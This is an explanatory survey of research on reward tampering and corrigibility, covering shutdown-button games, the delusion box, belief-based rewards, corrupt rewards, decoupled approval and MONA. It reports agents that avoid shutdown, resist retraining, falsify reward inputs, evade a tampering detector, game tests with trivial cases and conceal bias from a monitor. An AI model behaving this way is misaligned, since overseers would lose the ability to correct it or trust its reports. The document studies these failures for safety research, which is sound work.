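| --- | --- | --- |
| The system decides whether to obey | Continues | No |
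| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same, but it can avoid the button | Avoids the button | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, but so does the correct system | No, 0 |
| Utility indifference, if avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Utility indifference, if avoiding the button pays a little | Avoids the button | No |

In the last two designs, shutdown is worth exactly as much as the system would expect to get by continuing from the point where it could receive the order. The system therefore has no reason to resist once it reaches that point, but small costs and benefits determine whether it does reach it. Carey considers a small benefit just as realistic as a small cost, since the system might find another use for the button's parts. The same reasoning applies if the system can remove the mechanism that shuts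 it down, so he concludes that this version of utility indifference doesn't make a system preserve its shutdown behavior in other agents it builds.

He also considers giving the system, on shutdown, the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown. The system would then often be exactly indifferent, so its choice would be undefined. The human could break the tie, but the system would then defer to the human whenever it could affect the chance of a shutdown, which defeats the purpose of letting it make decisions.

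These games prove that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Carey chose the large loss and the 10% chance of a fault. With the same payoffs and a human who recommends the right action, a correct system earns 1.5 on average and a faulty one loses 24. If the chance of a fault were below about 6%, the human would gain on average even without a button. But a shutdown button is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and the proofs that an uncertain system will obey assume that its model is right.

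Checking the model against the human's behavior doesn't catch every error. Under one proposal, a system obeys for a trial period and then acts on its own only if its model has predicted the human's choices accurately. Carey imagines a system that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the human choose this action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then carries out the bad version. If the good version is to shut down, the system will ignore shutdown orders indefinitely.

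Carey argues for a small shutdown module that can override the system's actions and whose code people can verify separately from the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the system's reward function or beliefs contain serious errors. He thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but he doesn't construct one.

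## Rewards computed from false or corrupted information

An agent with no motive to change its reward function may still falsify the function's inputs, as when a chess program hacks the board to report false wins. Researchers have therefore proposed computing the reward from the agent's whole history or from its beliefs. They have also studied how much an agent can learn about its task when some of its rewards are false.

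### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) give an agent a box that can rewrite anything the agent observes. The box runs a program on each observation from the world before it reaches the agent. The agent chooses this program at every step as part of its action, and the initial program leaves everything unchanged. Ring and Orseau then ask which of four idealized agents would use the box. All four plan perfectly and differ only in what they maximize.

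A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with the maximum of 1. At the start it doesn't know that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and r the average reward it expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, even if the agent would get nothing without a box. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

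P > 1/(2 − r).

This limit is 2/3 when r = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r = 0.9. An agent that already does well may need to be more certain, but the limit stays below 1 as long as the agent earns less than the maximum.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, halved for each step of delay. Suppose a box that fakes observations could show this in two steps, while actually reaching the goal takes ten. If the agent assigns probability P to the box working, using the box has an expected utility of at least P/4, while doing the work has an expected utility of at most 1/1,024. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/256.

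A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It is the only one of the four agents that avoids using the box constantly, because the box can only return what the agent has programmed it to return, and constant use would keep the agent from learning about the world behind it. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. But an agent that only gathers knowledge has no reason to do any other task its designers want done.

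The reinforcement-learning agent can also keep observing the world, because it only needs to falsify the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer observe the world. Ring and Orseau then consider an environment that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its program or has it replaced by one that always takes the same useless action. With the box, the reinforcement-learning agent gets the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

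Everitt and colleagues add a small version of the box to their board of rocks and diamonds. The agent and its reward function now receive observations of only four tiles near the agent. Each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the observation of one of these four. The fake diamonds move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. If all four observed tiles lie in the goal area, four fake diamonds give a reward of 4 per step, although the board has only one real diamond.

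According to Claim 6, a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's inputs. Planning with the current reward function doesn't remove this goal, because that function also gives a reward of 4 per step for the pictures. Covering its lens blocks the view the agent needs to find its way, but if the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one without losing anything.

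### Utilities over whole histories

Dewey (2011) argues in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. He proposes an agent that predicts histories of its actions and observations and uses a utility function to calculate how good each one is, rather than predicting the reward it will receive. This agent could still increase its reward by seizing the reward channel, but its utility function need not assign any value to that increase.

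The agent still learns about outcomes only through its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function over observations, but it still uses the delusion box. A utility function that also takes the agent's actions into account can do better, because the history then includes the visits to the special tile that came before the diamonds appeared, and the function can withhold reward for those diamonds.

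Everitt and colleagues state in Claim 7 that if a deterministic policy reliably does the task, some history-based reward function avoids input tampering. Because the policy is deterministic, the history shows whether the agent has followed it so far, so the function can reward the agent until it departs from the policy. On their board, such a function gives a reward only if the agent takes one step up, then one to the right, and then stops.

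This is of little practical use, because designers who know the right moves could program the agent to make them. They would rather have a function that recognizes a finished task and leaves the agent to find an efficient way of doing it. Such a function has to infer what really happened from observations that the agent may have falsified, and Claim 7 doesn't explain how. Like a penalty written into the reward function, history-based rewards don't prevent function tampering, so designers would have to combine them with a method such as current-reward optimization.

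### Rewards computed from beliefs

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the state of the world. An agent that plans with a model of its environment already has to summarize its history to predict what it will observe next. This summary, called its belief state, might be a list of probabilities for the possible states or the internal state of a neural network. Hibbard's reward function takes the belief state as its input, so the agent's observations affect the reward only through its beliefs.

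Suppose an agent thinks the diamond has a 20% chance of being in the goal area, and its reward is this probability. If it tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens, it will see a diamond there whether or not the real one has arrived. Since it knows this, seeing the image doesn't change its belief, and the reward stays at 0.2. If it leaves the lens clear and pushes the real diamond into the goal area, the reward rises to nearly 1.

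However, the reward function now depends on how the agent's model represents its beliefs. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90% confident that it is in state 1. One predictive model might represent this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward is the first number. With the first model, the agent gets 0.9 for being 90% confident that the diamond is there. If the second model replaces the first, the agent gets only 0.1 for the same belief, and 0.9 for being 90% confident that the diamond is somewhere else. It will now keep the diamond out of the goal area, although neither the world nor the reward function has changed. The new model could come from tampering or ordinary further training.

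The agent may consider or ignore a coming change to its model, just as it may with changes to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues assume in both cases that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. According to Claim 8, a change-considering agent may then have an instrumental goal to preserve its model. In the example, the agent would expect to keep the diamond out after the switch, and its present model gives that a low reward. It therefore has a motive to resist further training, even training that would improve its predictions. If it can access the reward function, it could instead accept the new model and rewrite the reward function to match.

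According to Claim 9, a change-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. It evaluates every plan with its current model and assumes that the same model will determine its later actions. This removes only the agent's motive, so if the designers retrain the model and its representation flips, the agent will still pursue the reversed goal. The designers therefore have to check the reward function again after each change.

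Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve input tampering, provided the reward function can accurately infer from the agent's beliefs whether it has completed the task. If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent may gain by entering one of them, which it could do without falsifying anything it sees. Since the agent has no incentive to tamper with its model, the relation between world states and belief states stays stable, which makes the beliefs interpretable at least in principle. The designers still have to work out what the beliefs mean, which may be hard if they are thousands of numbers inside a neural network.

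The beliefs also have to contain the relevant information. A model trained to predict observations needs to track the real diamond only if its position could affect what the agent sees later. On the board it does, because the agent can clear its lens. If the pictures were permanent and covered the whole view, the real diamond would not affect any future observation, and the model could ignore it. The designers can reduce the problem by giving a reward only when it is clear that the agent has finished the task, which gives the agent a reason to keep its view unobstructed.

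Hibbard's method needs an accurate model of the environment. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replies that an agent without one will fail in much simpler and more serious ways than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for large errors in the model, but in the example with the two models, both predict the world equally well, and a reward function that fits only one of them still reverses the agent's goal.

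### When any reward may be false

The remedies so far assume that the designers can access the agent's beliefs or history. An ordinary learning agent has only its observed rewards, and some of these may be false, whether or not the agent caused the error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how well such an agent can do. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward.

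Their model, the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, adds one function to the ordinary kind. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function C, which can differ from state to state, converts it into the observed reward:

observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s)).

For the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a state without corruption, C returns the true reward unchanged. The agent sees only the result and knows neither C nor the true reward function. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for someone who knows both functions.

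If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy (Theorem 11). The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function changes so that all observations stay the same.

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. In one world, the shower reading is false: showering is really worth 0, and baking 0.8. In the mirror image, showering is really worth 1 and baking only 0.2, so the baking reading is false. Everything the robot observes is the same in both worlds. Over 10 steps, it gets these amounts of true reward:

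| What the robot does | Shower reading false | Baking reading false | Regret in the worse case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showers for 10 steps | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Bakes for 10 steps | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Spends 5 steps on each | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The two true rewards in each row add up to 10. The best possible results are 8 in the first world and 10 in the second, so any policy's two regrets add up to 18 − 10 = 8, and the larger one is at least 4. The robot reaches this limit by dividing its time equally. More experience doesn't help, because each new observation fits both worlds equally well.

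The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible corruptions, so it doesn't mean that every learning agent fails in practice. The designers may know that the sensor works in their laboratory, or that it fails in only a few places. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues therefore also examine worlds in which some states are known to be safe and at most q of the others are corrupt. To make the task easier, they also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay in it, and that high rewards are common.

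Theorem 16 shows that in some worlds, an agent that tries to maximize its true reward does almost as badly as possible, even though it treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best. In another world with the same observations, that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Only two states need to be corrupt. With 100 states outside the safe area, the agent loses 0.99 of a possible 1 per step in the long run.

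False evidence can also mislead a direct learning agent, even though the agent has no motive to falsify evidence itself. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a CIRL agent, which infers the reward from what a human does. In one of two states, the agent always misperceives the human's action as a sign that the human wants to be there. The agent can gather evidence about the human's preference only in this state, so it concludes that the state is the better one and stays. They add that this example was harder to construct than one for a standard agent, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

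### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the shower corrupts the robot's sensor, the robot can only learn about the shower's reward from a corrupt sensor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also receive information about the reward of states it isn't in. While in the kitchen, the robot could ask a person whether it should stand in the shower.

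They illustrate this with two states, whose true rewards are each 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first one is. With decoupled feedback, the agent gets a reading of both states' rewards in each state. If it reads 0 for the first and 1 for the second in both states, any other pair of true rewards would mean that both states are corrupt. The agent knows that at most one is, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1.

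Theorem 19 generalizes this by showing that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can get a reading from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. If at most two states are corrupt (q = 2), five readings are enough because at least three of them are correct and form a majority. Theorem 20 shows that the average regret per step of an agent that maximizes its expected true reward then shrinks to zero.

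This avoids the impossibility theorem only by assuming that the corruption is limited. Each state has to be either corrupt or reliable about everything the agent observes from there. That is plausible for a faulty sensor, but less so for a person with a consistent bias. If the person wrongly approves of scratched diamonds wherever the robot asks, all the readings agree and the majority is wrong. The agent also has to visit the corrupt states to collect its readings, which is acceptable under the theorem's assumption that no state is a trap.

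Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues expect stories about human values and careful human evaluations to meet the conditions more easily than CIRL. The robot could hear a story almost anywhere, and a supervisor could evaluate any situation while the robot is back in the laboratory. Decoupled approval, a later training method, also separates the feedback from the behavior that might corrupt it.

Designers who can't get such feedback can limit how hard the agent optimizes. Quantilization, proposed by Jessica Taylor, makes the agent choose at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 states, one is corrupt, and the threshold is 0.97. In the easy worlds described above, at least 30 states have an observed reward that high, so the agent has at most a 1 in 30 chance of ending up in the corrupt one. The best threshold keeps the average regret at or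 below about 0.06 per step, while the agents in Theorem 16 can have a regret of nearly 1. But if corrupt states are as common as good ones, choosing at random protects the agent much less.

### Language models checking a source of rewards

An agent also has to use the extra information correctly, and Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models do. His prompts describe a game with two options, where one pays a point and the other pays nothing. A source reports the result of each round, and its reports are accurate through round 4. From round 5 on, the payouts may be swapped, the source may report the opposite of every result, or both or neither may be true. If option M paid in the first four rounds and the source reports that W pays from round 5 on, either the payouts have swapped or the source is reporting the opposite of each result.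 The reports are identical in both cases, as in the theorem.

Nik Khah then adds one verified record, which gives the real result of round 5 or 6 next to what the source reported. An inverted source stays inverted, so one record settles the question. If the two results match, the source is accurate. The model has to answer with a single letter and has no room to reason in writing. Nik Khah used 64 versions of the game in four wordings each. As a control, he asked the same question without the record but with the correct answer printed in the prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers with the record, and in brackets with the answer printed:

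| After round 4 | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change, source accurate | 84% (100%) | 62% (100%) | 74% (96%) |
| Payouts swapped, source accurate | 76% (96%) | 42% (89%) | 52% (74%) |
| No swap, source inverted | 93% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 99.6% (100%) |
| Payouts swapped, source inverted | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) | 99.6% (98%) |

The models nearly always recognized an inverted source, but they often flagged an accurate one as faulty. The 72B model made this mistake in 38% of cases when nothing had changed and in 58% when the payouts had swapped. Before the run, Nik Khah had predicted 35% for the swapped cases.

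Details unrelated to the source changed the models' answers. Both Qwen models judged an accurate source correctly 24 to 35 percentage points less often when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. Llama lost 21 to 32 points when the letter for "accurate" came after the other answer's letter in the list they were drawn from. When the prompt stated that the source was accurate and nothing had changed, adding a matching record lowered Llama's score from 96% to 71%. Nik Khah offers no explanation for these effects.

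Some of the figures are weaker than others. Under the rules he registered in advance, a model must score at least 90% when the answer is printed, and its score with only a record must not exceed its score with both the record and the printed answer. Applied to each situation separately, these rules exclude both of Llama's figures for an accurate source and the 72B model's 58%. The 38% and the 32B model's smaller errors remain. The models also date from 2024, and a newer model, or one that can reason before it answers, might clear accurate sources more often.

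Nik Khah also tested whether the models would act on a correct diagnosis. The game introduces two new options, and the models answer a separate prompt about which one wins. If the source is inverted, the right choice is the option it reported as losing. In games where they had correctly identified the source as inverted, the Qwen models made this choice only 12% to 20% of the time, and Llama 37% to 44%. When told in the prompt what had happened to the source, the models chose correctly in about 99% of cases.

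## Training objectives that leave out the route through the reward process

An agent may gain by influencing its reward function or other things, such as the opinions of the people it serves. Path-specific objectives apply to both kinds of influence. Designers choose the causal routes through which an action may earn reward, and train the agent only on the action's effects through those routes. Decoupled approval and MONA, two methods for training neural networks, remove routes like the excluded ones by changing the feedback each action receives.

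### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" lists five things that can make a state subtle. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values, as with political views. The designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. They may be unable to enforce the reward if the agent can rewrite it. The law may forbid the reward, since a trading program that is rewarded for moving a market price could be manipulating the market. Or the designers may deliberately leave the state out of the reward, for example because another system uses it to measure how well the agent performs.

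An agent with no incentive to influence a delicate state is safe only if the state is also stable, which means that side effects are unlikely to harm the state. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security. Users who must type a command to delete their files are unlikely to delete them by accident, but an attacker can type the command too. Removing an agent's incentive is like removing the attacker, but the files still need protection against accidents.

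Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single counterexample shows that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function that designers can isolate, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. They add that several earlier methods, including current-reward optimization and counterfactual reward functions, depend on the same unstated assumption.

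### Holding the delicate state to its default course

The method divides the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. Let a be an action the agent is considering and ā a default action. Write Z(a) for the course the delicate state takes after a, and U(a, Z) for the total reward if the agent does a, follows its expected policy afterward, and the delicate state takes the course Z. An ordinary agent picks the action that maximizes

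E[U(a, Z(a))].

By Proposition 1, an agent with a path-specific objective maximizes

E[U(a, Z(ā))].

In words, it scores each action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have after the default action. (Strictly, the objective is the difference between this and the reward for the default action itself, but that doesn't depend on a.)

In the proof, Farquhar and colleagues remove every arrow in the causal influence diagram that leads into the delicate state, Z, from the agent's actions or from the robust state. No directed path then runs from the action through Z to the reward, so by the path criterion the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z. The arrows out of Z remain, so the agent still takes Z into account, for example by recommending different posts to people with different opinions.

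The designers have to estimate Z(ā), and there are three ways to do it:

| Estimate | How the designers obtain it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy baseline | Simulate the delicate state under a policy they trust | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the delicate state usually changes | Knowledge of its natural development |
| Fixed state | Keep the delicate state at its present value | A record of that value, and little expected change |

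However designers estimate the course of the delicate state, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If they used the course the state actually takes, they would be training the agent on the ordinary objective again.

Two designs for preventing reward function tampering fit into this table. When Z is the reward function, keeping it fixed gives current-reward optimization, and using a policy baseline gives the counterfactual reward function.

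### A person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way is slow and earns little. The short way earns more, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The delicate state is the person's position, and the agent has three possible actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
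| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Push the person | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. With a path-specific objective that keeps the person on the path, pushing them and taking the short way earns 0, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1.

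The method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write. In this small world, though, the designers could penalize the push. A penalty of 11 would make the ordinary agent's plan worth 10 − 11 = −1.

The agent does take the short way if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short way. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 with a penalty of 11 for each push. An agent that kept to the long way after an accident would score lower on both measures. Because the agent is indifferent to the person's position, its objective would also give it no reason to pull the person out of the river, even if it could.

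### A recommender system

The larger experiment uses a simulated recommender system that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A neural network picks an article for each user and gets a reward of 1 for a click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and all users become slightly more interested in whatever they are shown. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful ones. This selection favors networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

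Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since earning loyalty through good service seems fair. They then changed the score used to decide which networks get copied. The fixed version calculated the score as if preferences had never changed. The policy baseline used the preferences that would have developed under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user's favorite topic becomes a little more attractive at every step.

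Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

The users' preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, because the simulation makes users more interested in anything they see. Accurate recommendations changed them faster, because an accurate network shows a user the same topic repeatedly. The preferences in this simulation are therefore unstable, so removing the incentive doesn't protect them.

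### What experiments can't measure

When a path-specific effect takes more than one step, designers can't always learn it by trying actions and observing the results. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved in 2005 that such an effect can't be identified from experiments if some variable lies on both a permitted and a forbidden route.

In the recommender, whether the user returns is a variable like this. A good article makes a user return, and a returning user clicks more, which the training objective can include. But a returning user also sees more articles, which change the user's preferences and therefore later clicks, and the objective must leave this effect out. To separate the two effects, the designers would need a user who returns and clicks but whose preferences develop as if the user had stayed away, and no experiment can produce one.

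A simulation can run both histories and combine them. Outside a simulation, designers have to make assumptions about the causal mechanism that they can't test directly. They also have to draw the causal diagram, decide on ethical grounds what counts as delicate, and at least partly measure the delicate state, which is hard when that state consists of beliefs. If their estimate of Z(ā) is inaccurate, the agent still has no incentive to control Z as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. But the agent may act on mistaken assumptions about how people will respond.

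### Influence through shared information

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) criticize the earlier recommender design that predicts clicks from a user's original opinions. A commenter on their post first described a case where the design helps. Suppose the system suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves after declining one. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 50%. The user clicks on the first panda post with probability only 40%, but after clicking becomes fascinated and clicks on all the others. Cat posts then bring an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … ≈ 0.97 clicks, and panda posts bring 5 × 0.4 = 2. An ordinary system therefore chooses pandas, while one that predicts clicks from the user's original opinions estimates only about 0.66 clicks for pandas and chooses cats.

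In Armstrong and Gorman's example, a game sells weapons, and an AI chooses an opponent for a new player, who loses and then buys a weapon. A longsword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. If the opponent wins with the mace, the player overrates it and buys one. To stop this, the designers have the AI predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

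However, a player who faces a mace also learns how to use one. The AI therefore only ever observes two of these three situations:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's opinion | Player's skill | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longsword | Unchanged | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace | Mace |
| Mace | Unchanged | Mace | Never observed |

The objective depends on what the AI predicts in the last row. If the AI has learned that players buy the weapon they rate highest, it predicts a longsword and the design works. But skill and opinion carry the same information in the data, so the AI may equally well have learned that players buy the weapon they know how to use. It then predicts a mace and matches new players with opponents who carry one, exactly as it would have without the new objective.

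More data may include a few players in the last row, but they are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then choose opponents for everyone based on this one customer.

In the discussion, the designers of the original method agreed that side effects remain possible, and they renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. The example supports his point. The diagram correctly shows no incentive, but the agent's behavior also depends on how it generalizes to cases it has never seen.

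Armstrong and Gorman note that a counterfactual about a random future event avoids the problem, because the event is independent of anything the AI can observe or do now. This works when designers can build such an event into the system, as Armstrong did with the shutdown signal.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that needs no causal model. A supervisor gives the agent approval, a number for how good an action is, given its long-term consequences. Since approval already accounts for those consequences, the agent is myopic and maximizes only the approval for the current step.

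Myopia alone doesn't prevent tampering. If pressing a button immediately raises the approval score, a myopic agent learns to press it. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, asks the supervisor about the other, k, and learns only about k. If k is the button press, its approval is no higher than usual, because the agent chose separately whether to actually press the button.

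Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of k in state s. The action a leads to a new state s′, in which tampering may have added an amount c(s′) to the score. Policy gradient methods change the parameters of the policy in proportion to the observed score times ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. On average, the change is proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇log π(k | s)]
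= E[δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The tampering term splits into a product because s′ depends on a, and a is independent of k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so any change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely, and the average is zero. This leaves the update the agent would get without tampering. This result is Proposition 7 of the paper.

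As an example, suppose an agent either works, which deserves an approval of 1, or tampers, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes next. At present it does each half the time. The average scores are then:

| | Work | Tamper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True approval | 1 | 0 |
| Score if the feedback is about the executed action | 1 | 10 |
| Score if the feedback is decoupled | 6 | 5 |

With decoupling, tampering adds an average of 5 to both scores, so work stays ahead by 1, as it should.

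Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective, in which the reward process is the delicate state and the default action is a second action sampled from the agent's own policy.

The result assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. Earlier work on corrupt rewards had shown that learning is impossible without some restriction on how feedback can be false, but Uesato and colleagues consider this restriction too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own approval. For instance, an assistant might talk its supervisor into liking persuasive assistants. If tampering in the example adds 10 only to the score for tampering, that score averages 5 and the score for work stays at 1. If the agent tampers only one time in twenty, the score for tampering averages 0.5, which is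 less than the score for work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may remain safe when such actions are rare enough, but they don't prove it.

### The blocks in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a set of simulated 3D worlds in which feedback reaches the agent through physical objects. The distance between two blocks in the room encodes the score, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then opens a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

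| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

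Even the agent with secure feedback disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain, so decoupled approval with policy gradients did no worse than chance contact. (The Q-learning version needs a correction for the fact that the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without it, the tampering rate rose to 19%.)

Much of the improvement came from myopic approval, which reduced tampering from 78% to 26% with Q-learning. Adding decoupling lowered it to 12%. An agent trained on approval alone didn't look for the blocks, but it threw them if it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling therefore matters most when the agent comes across opportunities to tamper while pursuing its goal.

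The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every episode with tampering when tested on a separate agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval in these tests came from a network trained with secure rewards, so the supervisor was nearly ideal. It didn't penalize tampering, which makes the result more convincing, but it could supply the value of every action. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never carries out, and do so very often, because most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps.

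### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make myopic approval the center of a method for language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximize

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

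MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through several steps, none of which would have been enough on its own. In the causal diagram, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent has a control incentive only over the state, reward and approval of the current step. It gains nothing by preparing a hack for a later step, but it can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

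Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

In a programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a problem and then a program. It earns reward for tests that are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the problem, and for code that passes them. The ordinary agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. On a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a program that returns its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called the standard sorting function. Overall, the MONA agent got a lower reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

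In the loan task, the model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues invented the data so that the applicant's cash flow gives the right answer in 70% of cases and nationality gives it in all of them. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent roughly reached this limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it by describing the same finances more favorably for Welsh applicants, whom it was rewarded for accepting, than for English ones. A monitor that penalized any mention of nationality flagged almost nothing. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's didn't.

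The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment, though. In one run, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone of the summary. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is closest to reward tampering. On a 4 × 4 board, the agent's intended task is to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for each step, so an ordinary agent blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. MONA's approval for a move is the value of the resulting position to an agent that does the task as intended. A detour to the camera only delays the intended push, so it gets slightly less approval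 than the direct route.

These differences are only about 0.01 per step, and errors in the approval can easily hide them. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added noise, the agent had to look several steps ahead to finish the task reliably. They could still find a horizon long enough for the task and too short for the hack, but designers would have to know roughly how long a hack takes in order to choose one.

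In another experiment, two agents bid against each other at auctions. Ordinary training was expected to produce collusion, but the agents never settled on it, so the two methods gave the same results.

### The price of foresight

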